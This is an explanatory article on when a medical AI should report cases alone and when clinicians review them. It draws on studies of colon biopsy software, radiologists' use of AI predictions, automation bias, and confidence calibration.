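# Dividing patient cases between AI and clinicians: when a medical AI decides alone and when a person reviews

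## Three routes for a patient case

When patient cases are divided between AI and clinicians, software decides some cases alone, people decide others alone, and people decide the rest with the software's answer in front of them. Suppose a patient has had diarrhoea for months. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel (a colonoscopy) and sees nothing wrong, but takes a few small samples of the lining because some diseases show only under a microscope. In the laboratory the samples look normal too. At present a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, signs the report that tells the patient's doctor so. Should a program that rates the samples as normal be allowed to issue the report itself?

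### From tissue to image

The samples reach the pathologist as slides. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratory staff fix the tissue in a formaldehyde solution to stop it decaying, set it in paraffin wax and cut it into slices 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. They mount the slices on glass and stain them, usually with a pair of dyes that turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The pathologist studies the shape and arrangement of the glands and cells, and considers them alongside the patient's history and what the camera showed. One colonoscopy typically yields one to five samples, and each sample may fill several slides. The pathologist reads all the slides together and issues one report for the case, so a single abnormal slide makes the whole case abnormal.

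Pathology software needs a whole-slide image, which is a digital scan of the complete glass slide. Scanners that produce these images have existed since about 1990, according to *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025). *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical image size of more than 60,000 pixels in each direction, too large for a graphics processor's memory to hold at once. The laboratory in that study, at a general hospital in Taunton, England, therefore shrank each image and cut it into square tiles, usually 10 to 50 per slide. The software assigned a label to every tile, and the most serious one became the label of the case. Shrinking an image removes detail, and some of the inflammation that the software missed was visible only at high magnification. A pathologist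 who finds a folded or blurred slice can also ask the laboratory to cut another one, whereas an algorithm typically has to work with the image it gets.

### The three pathways

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes three routes that a case can take. On the AI-only pathway, the software's output becomes the final decision and no clinician looks at the case. On the clinician-only pathway, a clinician decides without seeing any AI output. On the joint pathway, the clinician sees the output and then makes the final decision. Rules called delegation criteria determine which route a case takes. Jia and colleagues base theirs on six factors, including the software's confidence in its own answer.

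For the patient with diarrhoea, the three routes might work like this. If the scan is out of focus, the case goes to a pathologist without a result from the software. If the software finds what looks like a polyp, the pathologist reads the slide with that finding on the screen. If the software is confident that every slide is normal and nothing else about the patient suggests otherwise, the report goes out automatically. Closing a case as normal or benign without further review is called a rule-out, and it is the only decision that Jia and colleagues would let their bowel biopsy software make alone. Every abnormal finding goes to a person, however confident the software is. A deferral is when the software hands over a case that it might otherwise have decided.

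Their paper proposes the three-way scheme but does not test it in a trial, and some of its authors have a commercial interest. David Snead and Simon Graham co-founded the company Histofy, and Harriet Evans works occasional sessions for it. The scheme is still useful because it requires designers to state whether a person will review each kind of case.

Most medical AI so far has worked on the joint pathway, in one of two forms. In the sequential form, the clinician reads the case and reaches a view before seeing the AI's output. In the concurrent form, the output is available from the start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the same division in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The FDA calls the sequential form "second reader" use, in which the marks appear immediately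 after a conventional reading.

When the clinician sees the AI's output affects both time and judgement. A sequential reader forms an independent opinion first, but must then take a second look, so this form can save hardly any time. A concurrent reader might go faster, but has no independent first impression to compare with the AI's output. Jia and colleagues point to evidence that AI advice can anchor clinicians to a particular diagnosis, and to a shortage of evidence that either kind of support improves results overall. They argue that a human check on every case does not reliably catch the software's errors and takes effort even on cases where it adds little, so the argument for an AI-only pathway rests on more than saved time.

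The joint pathway can come close to the AI-only one. A Danish study of healthy bowel lining, *Number of intraepithelial lymphocytes and presence of a subepithelial band* (2024), describes a possible future in which software screens biopsies and the pathologist only verifies the result, followed by a final stage in which normal biopsies are signed out automatically. The same algorithm could be used in both stages, but only in the first could anyone disagree with it before the report goes out.

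### Sorting a queue, and handing over a whole task

Mayall and colleagues built AI software that moves urgent cases to the front of a queue. Such software can look much like software that closes cases, but here pathologists still read every case. They had a backlog of large bowel biopsies, and the team sent odd-numbered cases through the AI and even-numbered cases through the usual route. The AI prioritized cases with signs of inflammation or neoplasia (abnormal growth, here nearly always a benign polyp called an adenoma). The mean time from scan to report for neoplasia was 2 days 17 hours with the AI and 5 days 20 hours without it. For normal biopsies, chance could explain any difference between the two groups. Mayall and colleagues say the method does not reduce pathologists' overall workload.

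At the case level, the software detected 95.65% (66 of 69) of those with significant disease or a polyp. The three it missed lost the chance to move to the front of the queue, but a pathologist still read them. If the laboratory had used the same labels to close cases, those three patients might have received normal reports.

US law makes this distinction for radiology software. Under federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, a triage and notification device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the ordinary standard of care remains the default for every case. Under the same regulations, software that helps detect or diagnose disease does not replace the clinician's own review.

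Delegation can also mean handing a machine one whole task, as in *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI. A manager rates a type of task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task before. A matrix then gives a default tier of autonomy. A well-defined, easily verified task with a mature AI gets tier 4 if errors would be minor, but only tier 2 if they threaten someone's safety. Older automation research by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, summarised in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), instead divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allows a different level of automation for each.

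If "reading large bowel biopsies" counts as one task, the danger of missing a cancer puts it in the high-harm column, and the low tier then applies to every sample, even plainly healthy ones. Dividing cases takes into account that samples within one task differ greatly in difficulty and in the consequences of an error. The two approaches overlap, since one could define "reading biopsies that look clearly normal" as a separate task. But someone or something must first decide which biopsies those are, and the risk lies in that decision.

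### What an error costs on each route

Four measures recur in all the evidence on this subject, and a small table with invented numbers can define them. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 cases, 400 of them abnormal, and software labels each one.

| | Software labels it abnormal | Software labels it normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case is abnormal | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Case is normal | 60 | 540 | 600 |
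| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all cases that are abnormal, is 40% (400 of 1,000). Sensitivity, the share of abnormal cases that the software labels abnormal, is 95% (380 of 400). Specificity, the share of normal cases that it labels normal, is 90% (540 of 600). Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cases labelled normal that really are normal, is 96.4% (540 of 560). The 20 abnormal cases labelled normal are false negatives, and the 60 normal cases labelled abnormal are false positives.

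If the laboratory closes every case that the software labels normal, pathologists read 440 cases instead of 1,000. The 60 false positives are among those 440 and do little harm, because a pathologist spends some minutes on each healthy sample and reports it as healthy. The 20 false negatives are among the 560 cases that nobody reads, so those patients may go without treatment or follow-up. For this reason, Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) concentrated on false negatives when they examined the mistakes of a colon biopsy tool in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*.

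Overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. The software in the table is right 920 times in 1,000. A second program with the error counts swapped, making 60 false negatives and 20 false positives, would be equally accurate, but it would send home three times as many patients with a disease that no person had checked for. On the joint pathway the gap would probably be narrower, because a pathologist reading the slides could still catch some of the 60.

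NPV describes exactly the cases that a rule-out program closes, but it depends heavily on prevalence. If the first program had a caseload with 100 abnormal cases in 1,000 and kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would miss 5 cases and correctly close 810. Its NPV would rise to 99.4% although the software had not improved. In that caseload, even a program that labelled every case normal, and so found no disease, would have an NPV of 90%. A high NPV therefore means little unless the prevalence and the program's sensitivity are also known.

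Not all of the 20 missed cases are extra harm, because pathologists miss things too. Mayall and colleagues list a small patch of inflammation among the things people commonly overlook. A fair comparison would be with the number of cases a pathologist would have missed among the same 560. Many studies cannot make this comparison because they treat the pathologist's diagnosis as the correct answer when they score the software.

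### The motive and the worry

The pressure to try this comes largely from staff shortages. The Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce* reports that in the UK, 10–12% of posts are vacant and requests for histopathology (diagnosis from tissue) have grown by about 4.5% a year since 2007, a rate that doubles requests in roughly 16 years. The Pathologist, a trade magazine, reported in July 2025 that only 5% of respondents to the College's latest census said their department met all clinical demand within contracted hours. That 5% is a rough guide, because the census had a response rate of 31% (Royal College of Pathologists, 2025) and overstretched staff may have been more likely to respond. Radiology is also short of staff. In Clinical Services Journal's *Staff shortages cause dangerous delays to cancer diagnosis*, eight in ten UK radiology leaders say that shortages are making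 patients' conditions worse.

Much of the work is confirming that nothing is wrong. Jia and colleagues put large bowel biopsies at 10% of all tissue requests and say that 30–40% of these biopsies are normal. Mayall and colleagues put the normal share at about 60%, and 58% of the slides that Evans and colleagues used were normal. These figures may differ partly because some count slides and others count patients, and partly because hospitals differ. If software closed every normal large bowel biopsy, pathologists would have about 3–6% fewer requests to review. The reduction in their hours would probably be smaller because, as Jia and colleagues warn, normal samples tend to be quick to review. The software would also need scanned slides, which only a minority of UK laboratories produce so far, according to the College.

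The risk is that the software misses a disease and nobody notices. Suppose the patient with diarrhoea has microscopic colitis, an inflammation of the bowel that usually leaves the lining looking normal through the camera. Evans and colleagues found cases of it, along with one cancer, among the slides that their tool had wrongly labelled normal. Nothing in the colonoscopy report would contradict the software, and the patient's doctor, given a normal result, has good reason to look for the cause elsewhere. Because the laboratory has no second opinion on file, the mistake is found only if the patient returns with symptoms and has another biopsy, or if someone reads the slides from a sample of closed cases.

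## An experiment on radiologists who see the AI's answer

Putting every case on the joint pathway should be safer than letting software close some of them if a clinician and an AI together do at least as well as either alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They first released the study as a working paper in July 2023 and have revised it since.

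The team recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and gave them past cases from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was an academic model called CheXpert, trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

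Most participants (159) read 15 different patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's answer. The last 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings showed how a person's opinion of the same X-ray changed. To score the answers, the team asked five chest specialists to assess every patient, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probabilities exceeded 50%. That standard is expert opinion rather than proof of disease, but the main results held under several other ways of constructing it.

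The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI alone was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking abnormal cases above normal ones. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3% and they spent 4% longer on each case. Seeing the patient's history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

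Average accuracy was little changed because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. Seeing the AI's answer also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure, and reduced it among those who had been confident that nothing was there.

### How the radiologists weighed the AI's evidence

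Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to these changes of opinion. It works with odds, which compare the chance that a finding is present with the chance that it is absent, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies the odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (log of the factor by which the AI's evidence multiplies the odds) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

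Someone who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1. The estimates for the radiologists were 0.26 and 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. The odds should then rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, which is a 67% chance. A radiologist with the estimated weights would put it at about 34%.

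Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect. By itself it would only waste some of the AI's value, because a change in the right direction helps even if it is too small. The harm comes from the radiologists also behaving as if the AI's evidence were entirely separate from their own. Both look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already counted much of the AI's evidence. If the AI gives a rare finding a 30% chance, that prediction alone should raise suspicion. But a radiologist who has already noticed the same faint shadow and allowed for it may have no reason to raise their estimate, and may even have reason to lower it slightly. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, though combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. In 22.5% of assessments, treating the evidence as separate implied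 a change in the wrong direction.

### Who should decide which X-ray

The team then calculated who should decide each case if the assignment depends only on the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10, treated a false positive as half as costly as a missed finding, and varied the cost of a miss. For airspace opacity, the AI would decide nearly every case if a miss cost less than $100. As that cost rises, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, but never more than about 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's answer. The AI decides the rest, however much a miss costs, because on those X-rays it agrees with the specialists at least as well as a radiologist does. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, far more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer.

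Agarwal and colleagues calculated this from the experiment's data and did not try the policy on new patients. The calculation also considers one finding at a time, but an X-ray with no opacity may still show a broken rib. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were no longer seeing the easy cases. The average does not describe every radiologist, since 48% of them did improve with the AI.

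Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined which radiologists improve with AI. He reanalysed the same 227 radiologists over 15 findings and scored each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.61% with the AI and 90.09% without it, so the gain across this wider set of findings was small at best. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, perhaps because they knew better when they needed help.

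Experience with a tool may also change how radiologists use it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether the radiologists learned that the software was usually right, began to check it less carefully, or lost some skill.

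### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The same reader can show both automation bias and its apparent opposite, automation neglect, by giving the AI too little weight in most cases and still following it in some where it is wrong.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, counted how often experts who had been right on their own became wrong after seeing a wrong AI prediction. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate two weeks later. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. The experts did better with the AI overall, but about 7% of the assisted estimates were such reversals. A ten-second time limit did not make reversals more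 frequent, but it made the errors larger. An earlier review that Rosbach and colleagues cite found rates of 6–11% in other medical fields.

That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so a wrong prediction must have misled the experts more often than that. A randomised trial in lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), reported the wrong predictions separately. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's in 93 of 120 such cases (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, which suggests that blind acceptance doesn't explain most of the matches. Only 12 had changed from right to wrong, compared with 477 changes from wrong to right among all 5,264 assisted readings. Assistance therefore corrected many more errors than it introduced, but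 human review was a rather poor safety net, because pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 cases where the AI failed.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) examined individual misses. Eight pathologists in France each read 115 slides of larynx (voice box) biopsies, once with an AI and once without. The slides showed benign tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can precede cancer), or invasive cancer. For each slide, the AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence score, marked as high or low.

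The pathologists made 920 assisted readings, 312 of them on slides with invasive cancer, and missed the cancer in 35. The AI had also missed it in 19 of those 35. These 19 readings came from six slides, and the AI's confidence was low on all six. Some of the tissue had been crushed or cut at an awkward angle, and one slide had cancer beneath a normal-looking surface. In five of the 19 readings, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. Two less experienced readers accepted AI answers as far off as low-grade dysplasia or healthy tissue, despite the low confidence. A head and neck specialist rejected one of the AI's answers of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but less dangerous.

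Over-reliance accounts for only some of the 35 misses. In 15 others, the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia even though the AI had correctly called the slide cancer, usually with high confidence. AI assistance raised sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%, reducing misses from about 54 to 35.

### Whether to show a doubtful answer

On high-confidence slides, the AI brought the pathologists' diagnoses closer to the experts'. On low-confidence slides, it made no measurable difference to that agreement and exposed the pathologists to the six wrong answers. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making low confidence harder to overlook, for example with a pop-up alert. A laboratory could also withhold low-confidence answers and send those slides down the clinician-only pathway, which would fit the finding that uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse. Pranav Rajpurkar,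 who co-authored the radiology experiment, has proposed something similar, according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. In his scheme, the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's answer only when they are unsure.

The larynx study did not test either remedy. Withholding the AI's answer would probably not have prevented every missed cancer, because pathologists working without the AI also missed the cancer on two of the six slides. A confidence score does not catch every error either. The AI misclassified three slides of high-grade dysplasia as cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

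### Where assistance helps

Many studies do find that clinicians improve with AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a customised chatbot, clinicians scored higher with the chatbot than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found sensitivity of 79% with AI and 66% without, but no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy.

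These figures compare clinicians with AI to clinicians without it. The decision about whether a person should review a case depends on a harder test, which is whether clinicians with AI outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved clinicians' diagnoses, but clinicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. They used 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine, and measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46,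 but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the pattern. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The larynx study fits this explanation reasonably well. Pathologists and software were about equally accurate at identifying invasive cancer (90.2% and 89.6%), and together they reached 92.7%. The chest X-ray result is worse than the general pattern, because radiologists with the AI's help did not outperform unaided radiologists either.

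On average, then, a clinician with AI is often no better than the better of the two alone, though there are clear exceptions. This is weaker support for dividing cases than it may seem, because only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their combined gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this may be because participants rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations without this feedback, people and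 AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When they received both, the combination did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Such feedback would also be hard to provide in a pathology laboratory, where a missed disease may never be discovered.

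## Six criteria proposed for colon biopsies

If clinicians improve on the AI's answer in some cases and not in others, a hospital needs a way to tell those cases apart before anyone reads them. The simplest way is to use the AI's own confidence. A system called CoDoC accepts the AI's answer when confidence is high and leaves the case to a clinician when it is low. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions need a person even when the AI is confident. Their March 2025 paper combines confidence with five other factors and applies the six criteria to COBIx, a program that reads large bowel biopsies.

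### The six factors

Each factor comes with a question, which clinicians and developers should answer together for the particular tool.

| Factor | Question for the designers |
|---|---|
| Type of task | Does the task suit this approach, and exactly which inputs, outputs and patients does it involve? |
| Clinical context | Which facts about the patient bear on the diagnosis but lie beyond what the AI can take into account? |
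| Criticality of the decision | How much does each possible output affect the patient's care? |
| AI confidence score | Does the score indicate how reliable the AI's answer is, for instance in a validation study? |
| Failure modes of the AI | Which cases does the AI often get wrong, even though they are within its scope, and would more training fix this? |
| Failure modes of humans | Where do clinicians often go wrong, so that the AI's answer might help them? |

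The design work has three steps. First, the team decides whether the task is suitable. Reading scans or slides tends to be, because most of the information is in the image. Intensive care is less suitable, because patients vary so much and treatment has to change with their condition. Second, the team defines the tool's scope. For a pathology tool, that means the body part, specimen type, stain, possible outputs and the patients it can safely serve, such as adults. A person handles any case outside that scope. Third, the team uses the remaining five factors to decide which route each case takes. These factors have no order of priority, and the team may have to return to each several times. It should also review the criteria whenever the developers update the AI.

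Criticality matters because a tool's answers can have very different consequences. An abnormal bowel biopsy may show cancer or a minor change that needs no treatment. Jia and colleagues would ideally have both the AI and a clinician contribute to the most critical decisions.

To illustrate AI failure modes, they cite studies of a prostate cancer tool that struggled with several unusual forms of the disease, including foamy gland carcinoma, named for the look of its cells, and cancers altered by hormone treatment. If more training does not solve such a problem, the criteria should send those cases to clinicians. That requires some way to identify the cases at risk other than the diagnosis itself. A patient's record can show that he has had hormone treatment, but nobody knows that a cancer is the foamy gland type until someone has looked at the slide.

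### Why a confidence score is not enough

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches observed accuracy. A calibrated tool correctly labels 90% of the slides it scores at 0.9. Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks, which most medical image software uses, tend to be overconfident. They add that researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate confidence.

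One basic method uses softmax, the network's last step, which turns its raw outputs into one number per possible answer. The numbers add up to 1, and the largest serves as the confidence score. Correct answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones, so the method is a reasonable starting point. But the numbers cover only the answers that the developers provided. If a disease was not in the training data, softmax has no number for it and divides the total of 1 among the wrong answers, one of which may get nearly all of it.

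Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves some errors. If a laboratory closes 1,000 samples that the software scores as normal at 0.99, about 10 of them will be abnormal. The risk per patient is higher, because most patients have several samples. *COBIx* (2025), University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's protocol for a validation study at ten UK sites, gives an expected average of three samples per patient. If errors are independent, the chance that all three labels are right is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%, so about 30 of 1,000 patients with three such samples each would have at least one wrong label.

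Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a group of patients for whom the score is worthless. Suppose the software gives 10,000 samples a score of 0.99 and gets 100 of them wrong, which is the error rate that score implies. If 20 of the samples come from patients with one rare disease, all 20 could be among the 100 errors and the software would still be well calibrated. No threshold on the score would separate these patients from the rest, but their medical history might.

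### A biopsy's route through COBIx

COBIx accepts scans of large bowel biopsies from adults, stained with the standard two dyes. Its first stage checks that the image is usable and excludes samples that contain tissue from the neighbouring small bowel or anus, samples with too little tissue for a diagnosis, and scans that are out of focus or show folded tissue. Jia and colleagues propose sending all of these to a pathologist. In the validation study, the equivalent check identifies poor images so that staff can rescan or replace them.

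Next, the software outlines structures such as glands and cell nuclei, and a neural network uses their features to assign the sample to one of five classes. One is normal, which University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust defines to include slight changes of no medical importance. The other four separate neoplastic from non-neoplastic disease, and urgent from non-urgent. Invasive cancer, high-grade dysplasia and lymphoma are neoplastic and urgent. Active inflammation, ulcers and dead tissue are urgent but not neoplastic. The two non-urgent classes cover all other abnormalities. Even a small area of cancer or high-grade dysplasia makes the sample abnormal, so the classes reflect the criticality of the decision.

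The route then depends on the class and the confidence score:

- If the software is confident that the sample is abnormal, a pathologist reviews it with the software's result available. The urgent classes can go to the front of the queue.
- If the software is not confident, a pathologist reviews the sample and may ask for its prediction.
- If the software is confident that the sample is normal and the endoscopy (the camera examination) was abnormal, a pathologist reviews it.
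- If the software is confident that the sample is normal and the endoscopy was normal too, the report can go out automatically.

Jia and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold for "confident" by measuring how far it reduces the rate of wrongly screened cases, but they do not give a figure. According to University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust, an automatic report would go into the patient's electronic record and perhaps to the patient's phone through the NHS app. A pathologist would look at the slides only if the patient's doctor asked or for a quality check.

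The option to ask for an uncertain prediction is debatable, because predictions in the middle of the range made radiologists less accurate in the chest X-ray experiment. The proposal would be safer if it required pathologists to read the slides before asking, so that they had at least formed an independent opinion.

### When the patient's history overrides the score

Graft versus host disease is one of two conditions that show why Jia and colleagues want information from outside the image. It occurs when a donor's immune cells attack the recipient's body after a stem cell transplant or, occasionally, an organ transplant. The disease is so rare in the population that COBIx has not learned to detect it. A sample therefore goes to a pathologist if the patient has had a transplant or a doctor suspects the disease, whatever score the software would have given.

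In spirochaetosis, bacteria colonise the surface of the bowel and cause very little other change in the tissue. Jia and colleagues use it as a hypothetical example of a condition that COBIx might handle poorly. If it did, a doctor who suspected spirochaetosis could have the sample sent to a pathologist.

The transplant rule is much more dependable than the spirochaetosis rule, because a computer could check every patient's record for a transplant. The spirochaetosis rule applies only if a doctor has already suspected the condition and written it on the request form. Doctors often take biopsies because they don't know what is wrong, and an unsuspected case with a confident normal score and a normal endoscopy would be reported automatically.

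The validation study may show whether the software handles some rare diseases better than expected. Under its protocol, hospitals search their archives for a long list of these diseases, which includes graft versus host disease but not spirochaetosis.

### Four invented patients

Suppose a laboratory counts any score of 0.95 or more as confident. Four patients might then take these routes.

| Patient | Endoscopy | Software's result | Route |
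|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 45 with diarrhoea for months | Normal | Normal, 0.99 | Automatic report |
| Woman of 60 with bleeding | A patch of red, swollen lining | Normal, 0.99 | Pathologist |
| Man of 38 with diarrhoea after a stem cell transplant | Normal | Not used | Pathologist |
| Woman of 71 with a large polyp | Polyp | Neoplastic urgent, 0.97 | Pathologist, with the software's result, as a priority |

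The first two patients have the same score, so only their endoscopy results distinguish them. The woman's pathologist should probably read the slides before seeing the software's answer, because that answer is in doubt. The software might also have returned a confident "normal" for the transplant patient, but this would mean little because it has not learned to detect the disease his doctors are worried about. The woman with the polyp does not benefit from the AI-only pathway, though she may get her diagnosis sooner. If the first man's score had been 0.80, a pathologist would have read his slides too.

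### Conditions in place of weights

The six factors have no weights, so they don't settle what to do when, for example, the score is high but the patient's history is slightly worrying. This is mostly not a problem in the COBIx example, because the AI-only pathway requires every one of these conditions: a sample within scope, a usable image, a confident normal result, a normal endoscopy and no history that points to a disease the software cannot detect. If any one is missing, a person reads the slides, however high the score.

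Vetoes are easy to explain and audit, but each added veto can reduce the number of healthy patients who get an automatic report. If five conditions each independently let through 90% of healthy patients, only 59% get one. Every newly discovered weakness is a reason to add another condition, and the proposal has no rule for when to stop. It also doesn't set an acceptable rate of missed disease. Two hospitals could both follow the six factors and still report very different shares of their cases automatically, with very different risks.

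Jia and colleagues leave the sixth factor, human failure, out of the COBIx example because, they say, the situations in which pathologists struggle are variable and poorly defined, and COBIx may also perform poorly on the same samples. Yet earlier in the paper they cite a study of colon biopsies which found that pathologists commonly have trouble naming the type of a serrated polyp (one with a saw-toothed outline under the microscope) and grading the dysplasia within a polyp.

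Both problems concern abnormal tissue, so they would not change which cases the software closes, but they could still affect the joint pathway. COBIx puts high-grade dysplasia in an urgent class, so the laboratory could ask for a second look whenever a pathologist grades a polyp as low and the software classifies it as urgent. The five classes do not distinguish between types of serrated polyp, so the software would help less there. According to the University of Warwick's *COBIx* project page, the software is expected to catch small areas of cancer that pathologists could miss. Missing these areas is also a human failure mode, so it seems odd to leave this factor out of the worked example when the project counts catching them among the benefits.

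None of the six factors covers harms that arise across many cases rather than in any single one. Jia and colleagues point out that clinicians build their expertise on simple cases. If software closes most of the normal biopsies, trainees will see fewer of them, and pathologists may come to think disease is more common than it is and diagnose it too often.

### How much the endoscopy check can catch

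The endoscopy check is the most original part of the workflow, because it compares the software's answer with evidence that the software did not use. In the earlier invented example of a laboratory with 1,000 cases, the software labelled 560 as normal, but 20 of those were abnormal. If the endoscopist had seen something wrong in 14 of those 20, and also in 100 of the 540 healthy cases, the check would send all 114 to a pathologist. The software would then close 446 cases instead of 560, and the number of missed patients would fall from 20 to 6.

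The remaining six would be patients whose disease did not show on camera, as is usual with microscopic colitis. *Evaluation of AI colon biopsy screening tool errors*, Clinical Laboratory International's trade-press summary of the error study by Evans and colleagues, reports that 21 of the 218 slides a related tool wrongly called normal had collagenous or lymphocytic colitis, the two main forms of microscopic colitis. The first man in the table could easily be such a patient, and under the rules he would get a normal report.

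A hospital could add a rule that biopsies from anyone with persistent diarrhoea go to a pathologist. Symptoms are part of the clinical context that Jia and colleagues want designers to consider. But the rule would probably remove many of the cases meant for the AI-only pathway, since diarrhoea is a common reason to biopsy a bowel that looks healthy. The check works best for polyps and visible inflammation, and worst for the diseases that justify a biopsy of normal-looking lining.

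The check also depends on the quality of the records. An endoscopist writes a report in words, and someone has to classify it as "normal" or "abnormal". Many older people have diverticula, small pouches in the bowel wall that often cause no trouble. If these count as abnormal, pathologists will read a lot of healthy samples, but excluding them requires an agreed list of findings to ignore. A patient may also have a polyp in one part of the bowel and samples from a healthy-looking area elsewhere, so the hospital must decide whether the polyp blocks an automatic report on the whole case. It probably should, because a pathologist normally issues one report per patient.

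Jia and colleagues describe what happens after a normal endoscopy and after an abnormal one, but the endoscopy report may also be missing or unclear. The cautious choice would be to send those cases to a pathologist. A missing transplant history is more dangerous, because a form left blank by mistake can look the same as the form of a patient who never had a transplant.

The validation study cannot fully show how well the rules work with poor records, because it requires an endoscopy report and clinical details for every patient and excludes cases with incomplete information. Ordinary hospital records may well be worse than the ones in the study.

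### What the validation study will test, and who is involved

A university repository still listed the paper by Jia and colleagues as a preprint in December 2025. The validation study is much larger than anything in the paper. Its public register entry, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), gives a final enrolment of 10,594. As of June 2026, the entry described the study as completed but had no results posted. The stated aim is for the computer program alone to report normal biopsies.

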